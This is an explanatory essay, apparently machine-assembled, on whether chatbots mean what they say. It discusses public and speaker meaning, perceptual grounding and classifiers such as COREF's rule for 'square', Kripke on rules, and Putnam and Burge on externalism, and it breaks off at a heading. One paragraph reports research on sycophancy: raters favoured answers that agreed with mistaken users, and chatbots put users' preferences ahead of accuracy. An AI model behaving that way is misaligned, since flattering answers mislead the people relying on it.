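# Can a conversational AI system mean what it says? Public meaning and internal representation in dialogue agents

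## What it can mean to "mean what you say"

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most dialogue systems now in use are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. A chatbot asked for the capital of Spain will normally answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) observe that most users and engineers take this answer to be obviously meaningful, while many philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists conclude from leading theories of language that it is meaningless.

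Part of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. One is whether a chatbot's words have their ordinary English meaning, so that when it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true if Madrid is the capital and false otherwise. Another is whether the system itself means, by those words, that Madrid is the capital. A third is whether the system takes it to be true that Madrid is the capital, which is a question about honesty, or whatever in a machine would correspond to honesty. Stone and Stojnić answer yes to the first question. They deliberately set aside whether Claude, the chatbot in their example, means anything by the words.

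The public meaning of a word or sentence is what it means by the conventions of a language community, whatever its user thinks it means. These conventions vary with time and place. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, mention "awful" and "bully", whose meanings have changed over the centuries, and "boot", which can mean the storage space of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. A single speaker cannot change the conventions at will, as Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty thought he could. If a visitor to Toronto says there is something in the boot, meaning the boot of a car, she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

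Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by uttering words on a particular occasion, and sincerity is saying what one takes to be true. In ordinary talk, what the speaker means matches both the public meaning of the words and what the speaker believes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a sincere speaker as someone who asserts a sentence to express a belief, and who usually picks a sentence whose public meaning fits that belief.

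Even in people, what a sentence means, what the speaker means by it and what the speaker believes can differ. Suppose a tourist in Budapest reads a line aloud from a phrase book without looking at the translation. The line is Hungarian for "There is no hot water in my room", and the receptionist sends someone up. The sentence has its public meaning and may even be true, but the tourist did not mean that there was no hot water, because she had no idea what she was saying. An actor who speaks the line "I poisoned the king" knows what the words mean, but he does not mean that he has poisoned anyone, and nobody in the audience would accuse him of lying. A shopkeeper who tells a customer "We have sold the last one", with three more in the back room, is lying. He means what his words mean and wants the customer to believe it, but does not believe it himself.

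A slip of the tongue can also make a speaker say something they don't mean. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but instead says "Rats belong to the family felidae". In a trivia contest, this speaker loses the point, even if everyone recognizes the slip. In another of their cases, Dr. X wants a patient, Mary, to get her medication. He looks at his watch, points at what he thinks is Mary's room, and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch has stopped. A nurse who gives the medication to Jane, at the wrong time, can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, although the doctor intended something else.

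A speaker can also be sincere and wrong. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, a student who texts a friend that "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Gödel proved it, and Luke's only source on the mathematician Peano is one short, mistaken article. His message is still about Peano, and it is false. This is a standard illustration of externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside its user's head. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast Luke with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the same sentence. A passer-by can read the tracks as English, but the ants haven't said anything.

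| Case | Do the words have their public meaning? | Does the speaker mean that by them? | Does the speaker take it to be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist with the phrase book | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Actor on stage | Yes | No, not in his own person | Does not arise |
| Lying shopkeeper | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Rats" for "cats" | Yes | No, she means cats | No, only what she meant to say |
| Luke on Peano | Yes | Yes | Yes, mistakenly |
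| Ants in the sand | No | There is no speaker | Does not arise |

The "yes" for the tourist is the answer most people would give. Some philosophers hold that words have meaning on an occasion only if someone utters them with a communicative intention, which is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that same intention. These philosophers must either explain that answer or reject it.

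### Two ways of being incorrect

Suppose two people say "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey". One understands the word "capital" but wrongly believes that the Turkish government sits in Istanbul. The other knows that the government sits in Ankara but misunderstands "capital" to mean a country's largest city, so he will also call New York the capital of the United States.

By the public standard, both speakers have said something false. The second had in mind that Istanbul is Turkey's largest city, which is true, but his listeners will not judge his sentence by that. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches. If he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false. The ants could not say anything false, because a sentence must have a meaning before it can be wrong.

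A false belief can look like a misuse of a word. DeVault, Oved and Stone, in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), describe a speaker who believes that every elm is less than 30 metres tall. Shown a taller one, he would presumably refuse to call it an elm, as if he misunderstood the word. Yet they hold that he still means elm by "elm" and merely has a false belief about the trees. A single wrong answer therefore seldom shows which kind of mistake it is. If a chatbot outputs "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey", an investigator has to check what it outputs about the seat of the Turkish government, and about New York, before deciding whether the error concerns the fact or the word "capital".

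### How a chatbot produces text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and gives each distinct token a number. One widely used method, Byte Pair Encoding, starts from single characters and adds sequences that occur often. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain that for English it is likely to produce a token for "ee" and none for "aa". Because the cuts depend on frequency, a token need not match a unit of meaning. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers it can calculate with.

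Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this already loses something essential, because "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector with which a token enters the model, but not of the vectors the model goes on to compute. Current language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism adjusts the vector for each token in light of other tokens in the text. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". During training, the vectors for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" move towards one set of values, and those for occurrences near "din" and "banging" towards another, because the separation improves the model's predictions. They cite experiments on BERT, an early transformer model, as evidence that such models distinguish the senses of a word. This leaves open whether a vector that tracks the difference between two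 senses means either of them.

The model uses these vectors to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the first and longest stage of training, the training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and slightly changes the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's units. When the model is in use, there is no correct token to compare with. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so it produces an answer about Madrid one token at a time. The choice usually involves some chance, and engineers control how much with a setting called temperature. The same question can therefore get different, sometimes incompatible, answers on different occasions.

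A language model can predict text well and still answer badly. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that next-token prediction does not explicitly include the normal aims of human language use. Developers therefore train the model further. People rate its outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second program, the reward model, to estimate how much people would like a given output. They then use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model's weights.

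The ratings are also biased. Stone and Stojnić report research in which crowd workers often preferred an answer that convincingly supported a mistaken user to one that disappointed the user. They connect this with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to put the user's preferences ahead of accuracy. A high score from a reward model thus shows that people would probably like the answer, but not that the answer is true, let alone that the system takes it to be true, although raters who know the geography will presumably favour "Madrid".

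The model's context is the conversation so far, often together with the developer's instructions and documents retrieved by a search. If a user objects that "capital" does not mean the largest city, the objection becomes part of the context and can change later answers, but the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use the system. A new conversation therefore begins without the correction, unless the operator has stored it and either supplies it again or uses it in later training.

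Many current systems accept images as well as text, and they can use tools to search the web, run code or operate a computer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise that language models learn from purely textual data therefore no longer fits many systems in use, though it remains to be shown that images and tools supply whatever text lacks.

A classifier is an internal procedure that determines whether a label applies to an input. COREF, a dialogue system that DeVault and colleagues use as their main example, has a classifier for "square" that applies the label to any rectangle whose ratio of length to width exceeds one by no more than a small tolerance. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses in its processing. In COREF, the symbol that records an object as square is an internal representation, and a programmer built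 it into the system.

In a chatbot, nobody wrote a rule for "square" or for "capital". Its representations form during training as patterns in vectors, and researchers have to work out afterwards what information they carry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of image models, whose first layers may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine the results into faces or objects. A word's meaning is distinct from a system's internal representation of it. If a programmer widened COREF's tolerance, the system would label different objects square, but the English word would mean what it meant before.

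### Searle's charge

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, even though he understood no Chinese. He argued that a computer running such a program understands no more than he would, and that any meaning computers' symbols appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those ...".

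The mention of programmers fits some machines better than others. When a bank's software fills a customer's name into a form letter, the bank's staff have already decided what to tell the customer. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot's designers do not settle the form and content of its output in this way. No engineer at Anthropic decided that the sentence about Madrid should appear. That leaves the users, who can read the sentence as English and learn from it, just as a Chinese reader could learn from the answers that Searle hands out. This does not yet answer Searle, who was asking whether anything on the machine's side amounts to understanding.

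DeVault and colleagues treated the charge as a design problem. Their explicit goal was that conversational systems "should mean what they say", and they asked what a system such as COREF would need in order to mean square by "square".

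## Treating a word's meaning as an internal classifier

Many AI researchers at the time would have answered that COREF needed sensors. They favoured perceptual grounding, which means linking a system's internal symbols to the world through sensor data. In the boldest version of this idea, a word's meaning is just that link, so a system's meaning for "square" is the classifier it uses to decide whether something is a square.

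The idea answers a problem that Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrated with a dictionary. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more symbols she cannot read. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually manage, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because she knows much about the world and about what people write. If she had no first language, she would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

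Harnad's proposed solution was to connect some elementary words to perception. Horses cast many different shapes on the retina, and a learner has to find the features that separate them from mules and donkeys. Harnad suggested a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. "Horse" would then name whatever the resulting detector picks out, and "stripes" could have its own detector. Other words could get their connection to the world from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify the first zebra they see.

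Harnad wrote that a system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses has only a label until it can combine that label with others into statements. Some engineers were less cautious and equated a word's meaning with a perceptual measure. DeVault and colleagues list three such proposals, for the words "pushed", "green" and "square".

### Meaning as a pattern in sensor data

DeVault and colleagues report that Oates, Schmill and Cohen (2000) equated the meaning of "pushed" with distinctive sequences of a robot's sensor values. *Robot Baby 2001*, by Cohen, Oates and colleagues, explains how a robot can find such sequences. Their robot recorded its sensor readings ten times a second. Whenever it drove past an object, the object's image drifted towards the edge of the camera's view and disappeared, so these drives produced recordings of roughly the same shape. To compare two recordings,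 a program stretched and compressed their time axes until they matched as closely as possible, then measured the remaining difference. It grouped similar recordings together, and the most typical recording in each group became a prototype that the robot could use to plan its next actions.

People still cut the recordings into episodes by hand, but nobody told the program which groups to form, and its groups closely matched a human judge's. This matters for Searle's charge that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of its programmers and users. Cohen and colleagues concede that the charge fits most AI systems, whose engineers supply the meanings, but they wanted the robot to find its own. They count a representation as meaningful if it indicates some condition in the world and the robot uses it to decide what to do.

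*Grounded Semantic Composition for Visual Scenes* (Gorniak and Roy, 2004) models the word "green" as a probability distribution over colours. Its system, BISHOP, processed computer-generated scenes of up to 30 cones, all the same shape and size and either green or purple. It averaged the red, green and blue values of each cone's pixels and used the distribution to calculate how well the cone fitted the word. It could also combine words, and found the right cone for "the left green cone in front of the back purple one". On descriptions from three speakers, BISHOP chose the right cone 59% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

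Gorniak and Roy also found that some words cannot be defined by a fixed measure. An earlier system of Roy's represented "highest" by a distribution centred on a particular height in the picture, so it rated an object near that height as a better match than a higher one. BISHOP instead ranked the objects in the scene. "Middle" had four visual interpretations, depending on how the cones were arranged.

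According to DeVault and colleagues, *Contentful Mental States for Robot Baby* (Cohen, Oates and colleagues, 2002) defined the meaning of "square" as the probability that someone says "square" when the object under discussion appears to have a certain height-to-width ratio. In an invented example, if speakers used the word for 70 out of 100 objects with a ratio of 1.08, the probability at that ratio would be 0.7.

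These proposals have several advantages. They explain how a system gets from a word to an object, which a dictionary cannot do. Researchers can test them, since a system with a poor classifier for "green" will pick the wrong cones. The link between the word and the cone also holds whether or not anyone reads the program's symbols. In *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, Cohen and Beal (1999) state the general view behind such work, functionalism. It judges how well a system understands its inputs by whether it responds with the right outputs. On this view, a robot that keeps clear of the walls understands its sensors.

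But someone has to decide which outputs are right. Gorniak and Roy counted an answer as right when BISHOP chose the cone the speaker had described. That standard came from the speaker and could not have come from BISHOP's internal colour distribution. If the distribution had been badly off, they would have said that BISHOP was getting "green" wrong.

### What COREF's rule allows

COREF's rule for "square", written as a formula, shows where the difficulty lies. It accepts a rectangle if

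length / width ≤ 1 + ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. DeVault and colleagues do not give its value, which makes no difference to their argument. The numbers below are therefore only illustrative.

| Sides as measured | Length / width | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 5.0 cm | 1.00 | Square | Square | Square |
| 5.1 × 4.9 cm | 1.04 | Not square | Square | Square |
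| 5.4 × 5.0 cm | 1.08 | Not square | Not square | Square |
| 6.0 × 5.0 cm | 1.20 | Not square | Not square | Not square |

A system with a camera needs some tolerance. If the camera misjudges each side of a real 5 cm square by a millimetre, it may report sides of 5.1 and 4.9 cm, and a rule with no tolerance would reject the square. A rule with any tolerance above zero also accepts some rectangles that are not square. With ε at 0.10, it accepts the 5.4 by 5.0 cm rectangle.

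COREF's programmers gave it a hand-built description of each object instead of a camera, so there was no measurement noise to allow for. It is an example of what a classifier does, but not of successful perceptual grounding.

Suppose now that the classifier is the meaning. The following argument shows that COREF could then never misapply its own word:

1. What a system means by "square" at a given time is the classifier it uses for "square" at that time.
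2. A system applies a word correctly, by its own meaning, if the object fits what the system means by the word.
3. The system calls an object "square" only if its classifier accepts the object.
4. Therefore, whenever the system calls an object "square", it applies the word correctly by its own meaning.

On the classifier view, with ε at 0.10, "square" in COREF's output would mean a rectangle whose ratio is at most 1.10. The 5.4 by 5.0 cm rectangle has a ratio of 1.08. An English speaker would say COREF got the shape wrong, but on this view the label is correct because it belongs to a language that sounds like English but isn't.

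A defender can find some room for error in the third premise. Suppose a rectangle measures 5.6 by 5.0 cm, a ratio of 1.12, but the camera reports 1.09. If the system means the object's actual ratio, and not the camera's reading of it, then the label "square" is wrong even by the system's own standard. This accounts for measurement errors, but not for the rectangle of 5.4 by 5.0 cm, which COREF calls square even when every measurement is perfect. Someone who identifies a word's meaning with the sensor values, as in the proposal for "pushed", cannot make this reply.

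If the classifier is the meaning, it is also hard to explain how a system can correct a mistake. Say a user tells the system that the rectangle is not a square, and the system responds by reducing ε from 0.10 to 0.05. It used to output "It's a square", and it now outputs "It's not a square". On this view, the first sentence meant that the ratio was at most 1.10, and the second means that the ratio is above 1.05. The ratio is 1.08, so both sentences are true and the second does not correct the first. The system has only changed what it means by "square". DeVault and colleagues raised this problem in 2006: a system can learn that it was wrong about squares only if "square" keeps its meaning while the classifier changes.

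The same reasoning applies to two systems at one time. If one has ε at 0.10 and the other at 0.05, the first will call the rectangle a square and the second will deny it, but they will not be disagreeing. Two systems that learn from different examples will almost never have exactly the same classifier, so they will almost never mean the same thing by a word. Similar meanings are often good enough for conversation in practice, as a defender may reply. But we can't determine from that similarity which system is right about the rectangle, and that question has a plain answer.

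Defining the meaning of "square" by how often people call a shape "square" comes closer to public usage, because it takes other speakers into account. But it also includes their mistakes. If most people mistake a slightly tilted rectangle for a square, the probability that they call it "square" will be high, even though it isn't one.

A system can still use classifiers, since it needs some procedure for applying its words, and ε may be a sensible part of that procedure. The arguments count only against the claim that the procedure also determines which applications are correct.

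### Kripke on dispositions

The meaning might lie in everything the system is disposed to do with a word, in any circumstances, rather than in the current setting of one number, but Saul Kripke argued against this kind of view in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his main example, someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All her past answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke called "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. She is now asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant addition all along, so that 125 is the right answer and 5 is wrong.

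Kripke raised three objections to the obvious reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in during her lifetime, whereas addition covers all numbers. Second, she may be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions fit some unusual function that she calculates perfectly, and we can count the forgotten carries as errors only if we already know that she means addition. Third, a complete record of her dispositions would show only what she will answer, but if she means addition, there is an answer she ought to give, whether or not she gives it.

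COREF's rectangle raises the same problem as the forgotten carry. COREF's dispositions fit equally well with its meaning "square" and being mistaken about some rectangles, or with its meaning "rectangle with a ratio of at most 1.10" and never being mistaken. No further test of how it applies the label will decide between the two.

Some philosophers reply that meaning depends on what a speaker would say under ideal conditions. They then have to describe those conditions without defining them as the ones in which the speaker applies the word correctly, and Kripke doubted that anyone could do this.

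A written rule does not by itself determine what counts as a mistake, even if having one seems to give a machine an advantage over a person. Harnad, following Wittgenstein, distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. A thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature falls below 70 degrees but contains no statement of that rule, whereas COREF does contain its rule for squares. But as Kripke pointed out, a real machine can break down. It counts as malfunctioning only because its designer intended something else. If COREF's designers intended "square" to apply to squares, and chose ε as a rough compromise, their intention makes the label on the rectangle a mistake. The programmers then supply the standard of correctness, as Searle said.

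Kripke drew from his argument the much more sceptical conclusion that no fact about an individual makes her mean one thing rather than another. One can reject that conclusion and still accept what he says about dispositions.

### Robots that agree on colour words

A group of systems might be able to supply a standard for its words even if a single system cannot. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, simulated populations of typically ten artificial agents that started without any colour words. Their input came from measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 standard colour chips. Each agent learned its own colour categories, each a small neural network that responded most strongly to certain colours.

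The agents learned words by playing a guessing game, which went as follows:

1. Two agents see the same few chips, usually four, and the speaker privately chooses one.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits this chip and none of the others. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables.
3. The hearer looks up the word, finds the category it associates most strongly with it, and points to the chip that fits best.
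4. If this is the wrong chip, or the hearer doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the chip it had chosen.
5. Both agents adjust the strength of the link between the word and the category. In the published runs they added 0.1 after a success and subtracted 0.1 after a failure, and a success also weakened competing links.

After 10,000 games, the agents succeeded about 90% of the time, and their categories had become more alike. Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between the agents' sets of categories, which is zero if the sets are identical. Within a population, this distance was 9.2 to 9.8 when the agents learned categories on their own, and 0.3 to 0.6 when they also played the guessing game. Separate populations developed different categories, about 4 to 6 apart. These results weaken the worry that systems with separate classifiers will never mean the same thing, because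 communication can bring the classifiers very close, though not make them identical.

DeVault and colleagues nevertheless complain that the simulation treats all failures alike. Suppose that nearly every agent uses "wabo" for green. In one game, the speaker correctly says "wabo" for a green chip, but the hearer, who has only just joined the population and links the word with blue, misunderstands and points to a blue chip. In another game, a speaker who wrongly links the word with blue says "wabo" for a blue chip, and the hearer understands it in its usual sense and points to a green one. Both games score zero, and in both the speaker and hearer weaken the links they used, so the speaker who used the word correctly is penalised just like the one who misused it.

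An observer could compare each agent's usage with the majority's and identify which agents deviate. In a language the agents have just invented, correct usage may even be nothing more than majority usage. But the agents cannot make this comparison, and all they can do to settle a disagreement is point. Steels and Belpaeme wanted to find out how robots could come to share categories well enough to communicate, and their simulation shows how. It does not explain what makes one robot's use of a word correct when another robot misunderstands it.

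In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the simulation, Harnad (2005) objected that colour categories are not typical of categories in general, and that there is more to language than naming. He thought that language evolved because it let people acquire categories through instruction instead of trial and error. The agents in the guessing game cannot instruct one another this way because they cannot say what makes something "wabo".

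### Function, causal history and dialogue

The classifier view is easier to defend if we give up the claim that the classifier is the meaning and consider the classifier's function instead. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to indicate how much petrol there is, even when it fails to do so. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this idea. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, a state represents a condition if it indicates that condition, has the function of indicating it, and acquired this function through learning.

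Ruth Millikan also explains representation by function, but she derives the function from a history of selection. In *Biosemantics* (1989), she discusses beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger. Even if many of these alarms are false, a slap still means danger, because the habit survived thanks to the times when there was danger and the others took cover.

Such a theory gives the expected answers for COREF. If the internal symbol's function is to indicate squares, COREF misrepresents the 5.4 by 5.0 cm rectangle as a square. A smaller ε makes COREF better at the same job, so retraining corrects a mistake without changing what the symbol means. Two systems with different tolerances can mean the same thing if their classifiers have the same function.

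It is hard to say what gives the symbol that function and not a slightly different one. If the designers do, they again set the standard. If training does, it has to favour squares over everything that resembles them. But if the people who label the training pictures can't tell a square from a rectangle with a side ratio of 1.02, the resulting classifier will be as good at finding things that look square to people as it is at finding squares. Its history of success then doesn't determine which of the two the symbol has the function of detecting. Philosophers have long argued over the same problem in frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things.

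Researchers also met practical difficulties when they tried to apply Dretske's theory to real robots. Cohen and Litch (1999), in *What are contentful mental states*, found the theory attractive in many ways and did not reject the whole approach, but they argued that it depends on a distinction between kinds of representation that nobody can maintain in practice for robots. Engineers still cannot use the theory as a simple test of what a robot's states represent.

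We can also separate meaning from accuracy by looking at a symbol's causal history. DeVault and colleagues discuss a system by Yu and Ballard (2004), which tracked a person's eyes to find what she was looking at when she said "paper", and linked the word to that part of the camera image. On a causal view, the system's symbol stands for paper because paper caused the experience from which the system got it. If the system then fails to recognise another piece of paper, it is wrong about paper, rather than right about something else. But the object that caused the experience was also white, flat and rectangular, so one encounter does not settle which kind of thing the symbol stands for. People also use many words for things they have never seen.

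Staffan Larsson kept classifiers in his theory of meaning but made them open to correction in conversation. *Formal Semantics for Perceptual Classification* (2015) describes a game in which one player places an object on a surface and says "left" or "right". The other player's classifier for "right" draws a boundary somewhere across the surface. If the classifier's result matches what the first player said, the second says "okay". If not, the second player assumes that the first is correct, says "aha" and adjusts the boundary. Larsson treats each player's classifier as that player's own take on the word's meaning, and the players bring their takes into line through conversation. Schlangen's *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) mentions later work by Larsson and Myrendal on how people openly negotiate what a word means.

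This is a considerable improvement on the view that what a system means by a word is just its current classifier. If a classifier is only one player's take on a word's meaning, it can be wrong, and adjusting its boundary can count as learning. But the rules of the game settle in advance which player is right. In ordinary conversation either speaker may be mistaken, and a system that always gave way would soon pick up other people's errors. Larsson's theory shows how a classifier can change in response to a correction, but we still need to explain what makes the correction right.

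### What image input adds

Systems that accept pictures as well as text are now common, so perceptual grounding is no longer limited to robots. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes a popular design in which developers train a mapping between a language model's vectors and those of an image encoder, a program that turns pictures into vectors. Training on captioned pictures can then associate words with what the pictures show. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) argues that pictures should help most with concrete words, whose objects look fairly similar from case to case. Pictures should then help more with "square" or "green" than with "capital", since nothing visible in a photograph of Madrid makes it the capital of Spain.

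For concrete words, this answers part of Harnad's dictionary problem. Schlangen describes a text-only model that, in 2022, described the colours green and red quite well. When a user held up two objects and asked which was green, the model repeated its description because it could not see them. A model with a camera can compare the objects.

A controlled experiment suggests that models can learn links between words and their surroundings during training, and not only word patterns. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports tests on small models in an artificial setting, where one set of tokens described the surroundings and a separate set served as words. A token from each set could stand for the same thing, but the model had no built-in information that the two were related. The model gave a word a higher probability when the matching token was present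 in the surroundings. Simple counts of how often the two occurred together could not fully explain this effect, which the researchers found again in transcripts of conversations with children. In the artificial setting, however, the surroundings consisted of tokens too.

Larger systems do not always use the pictures they receive. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization* cites several studies from 2025 in which the language model often overrode the image encoder and sometimes answered without relying on the picture. If such a system says that the banana in a photograph is yellow, it may be drawing on the many texts that call bananas yellow. A photograph of a banana painted blue would better test whether the system uses the picture. A system that accepts images can therefore have less perceptual grounding than it appears to have.

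Pictures also do not reliably make models better at language. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reviews attempts to add pictures when training small models on limited text. Most failed to beat standard models, and some did worse on language tests, partly because captions are a poor sample of language. The paper also cautions that an improvement in word meaning will show up only on tests of word meaning. These findings therefore do not show that pictures contribute nothing, and they may not carry over to much larger models.

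Pictures also give a model only limited contact with the world. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) repeats a comparison in which models have gone from "reading" to "watching TV". A television viewer can see a robot push a box but cannot feel the box resist, as the robot's own sensors might. Robots and systems that act on what they perceive can have more contact with the world. Some researchers doubt that perception is needed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) tentatively suggests that patterns of words could ground a model's output if things in the world caused those patterns in the right way.

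The arguments about COREF's rule would still apply to a system with perfect vision. An image model may have learned its boundary between squares and other rectangles from millions of pictures, whereas COREF's programmers wrote theirs by hand. Further training can move the learned boundary, and another model will have a different one. If the meaning of "square" is the classifier, neither model can be wrong when it sees a rectangle clearly and calls it a square.

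More accurate labels would not remove the problem, because labels express people's judgments and people disagree. Schlangen argues that a model trained to caption pictures conforms to the usage in its training data but cannot give or dispute reasons for that usage. He mentions "weed" as a category for which the data are unlikely to contain a single correct standard. A model can learn what dandelions look like and which labellers called them weeds. But if a gardener who grows dandelions for salad objects to calling them weeds, a clearer picture of the plant will not resolve the disagreement.

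## Borrowing a word's meaning from a community

The gardener and the labellers can all recognise a dandelion, but people also talk about things they could not pick out in even a clear picture. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet he held that he meant elms by "elm" and beeches by "beech".

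He might point to a beech in a park and ask a botanist, "Is that an elm?" If "elm" meant whatever matched his own concept, the correct answer would be yes, because a beech is a common tree that sheds its leaves. The botanist correctly says no. So he was asking about elms, although he knew nothing about them that distinguished them from beeches.

### Water, aluminium and arthritis

Putnam attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. The first was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever the world around her was like. The second was that a word's meaning determines what the word applies to. Together they imply that if two people are in exactly the same psychological state, their words must apply to the same things. Putnam used a thought experiment about an imaginary planet to show that this conclusion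 is false.

Putnam's Twin Earth is like Earth in nearly every respect, and many of its inhabitants even speak English. In place of H₂O, its lakes and rain consist of a liquid with a very complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", and in everyday conditions nobody could tell it from water by looking at it or drinking it. Putnam imagined an ordinary speaker on each planet in 1750, before chemists on either could analyse the liquid, and supposed that the two were exact duplicates in their feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. In his view, "water" still applied to H₂O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when his duplicate did. A glass of XYZ on Earth would therefore not have been a glass of water, even though nobody in 1750 could have detected the difference.

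Putnam argued that chemists discovered what "water" had applied to all along, rather than narrowing the meaning of a word that had covered both liquids in 1750. He based this on how people teach the word. Someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, provided that others usually call that liquid water too. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of research. Putnam did not think that chemical composition always decides, however. Jadeite and nephrite have quite different compositions, and both are jade. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he thought, there would have been two kinds of water.

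In another of Putnam's examples, pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium", and they call aluminium "molybdenum". He supposes that an ordinary cook on either planet could not tell the two metals apart, but that any metallurgist could. Which metal the cook's word applies to then depends on other people in her community who know more about metals than she does.

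Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended this kind of argument from words to thoughts. He describes a patient who knows a good deal about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

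Burge then imagines the same man, with the same personal history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. When this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh," he is right. But he does not believe that he has arthritis there, since his community's word does not mean arthritis and he has no other word that does. Everything inside him is the same in both situations up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, but his beliefs differ because other people use the word differently.

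Someone who thinks that meaning depends only on the individual can reply that the patient had his own, broader concept, and that what he told the doctor was true by that concept. But then he had no reason to take it back. He would only have learned that his doctor uses the word differently, like the British visitor to Toronto who finds out about "boot". Instead, the patient reacts as if he had been wrong about his disease. This makes the reply less natural but doesn't refute it, since he might just be adopting the doctor's vocabulary for convenience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers have widely, if sometimes reluctantly, come to accept Burge's general conclusion.

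Jackman writes in *Convention and Language* that a speaker's ability to tell things apart can underdetermine what she is talking about, or even misidentify it. The elm example shows the first problem, because what Putnam knew about elms fitted beeches equally well. The arthritis example shows the second, since the patient's beliefs about arthritis fitted some other range of ailments better.

### Who fixes the meaning

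Putnam called the cook's reliance on the metallurgist an example of the division of linguistic labour. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and others can tell whether something is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only a few need to know how to test for it. He gave "chair" as an example of a word that involves no such division. He thought that many words are like a steamship, which needs a crew, though philosophers had tended to think of them as tools like a hammer, which one person can use.

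An expert can help determine what someone else means only if something connects the two speakers. Kripke described such a connection for proper names in *Naming and Necessity*. *The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp 2022) summarises his theory: one or more people introduce a name as a label for something, in a kind of baptism, and the name then spreads from them to others. Someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but cannot say what distinguishes him from other physicists can therefore still refer to him, through a chain of speakers that goes back to Feynman himself.

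*Kripke's theory of reference* quotes Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would be repeating the name without meeting this condition.

Putnam thought that a speaker also needs some knowledge to count as knowing a word like "tiger". If someone points to a snowball and asks, "Is that a tiger?", his word still applies to tigers, but we would not say that he knows it. English speakers have to know that tigers typically have stripes and be able to tell tigers from leopards, though they need not be able to tell elms from beeches. Putnam imagined a stricter community, whose members would say that a person did not know their word for elm unless she could recognise the tree. A speaker's competence with a word is therefore a separate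 matter from what the word applies to when she uses it.

### Three conditions that people fail

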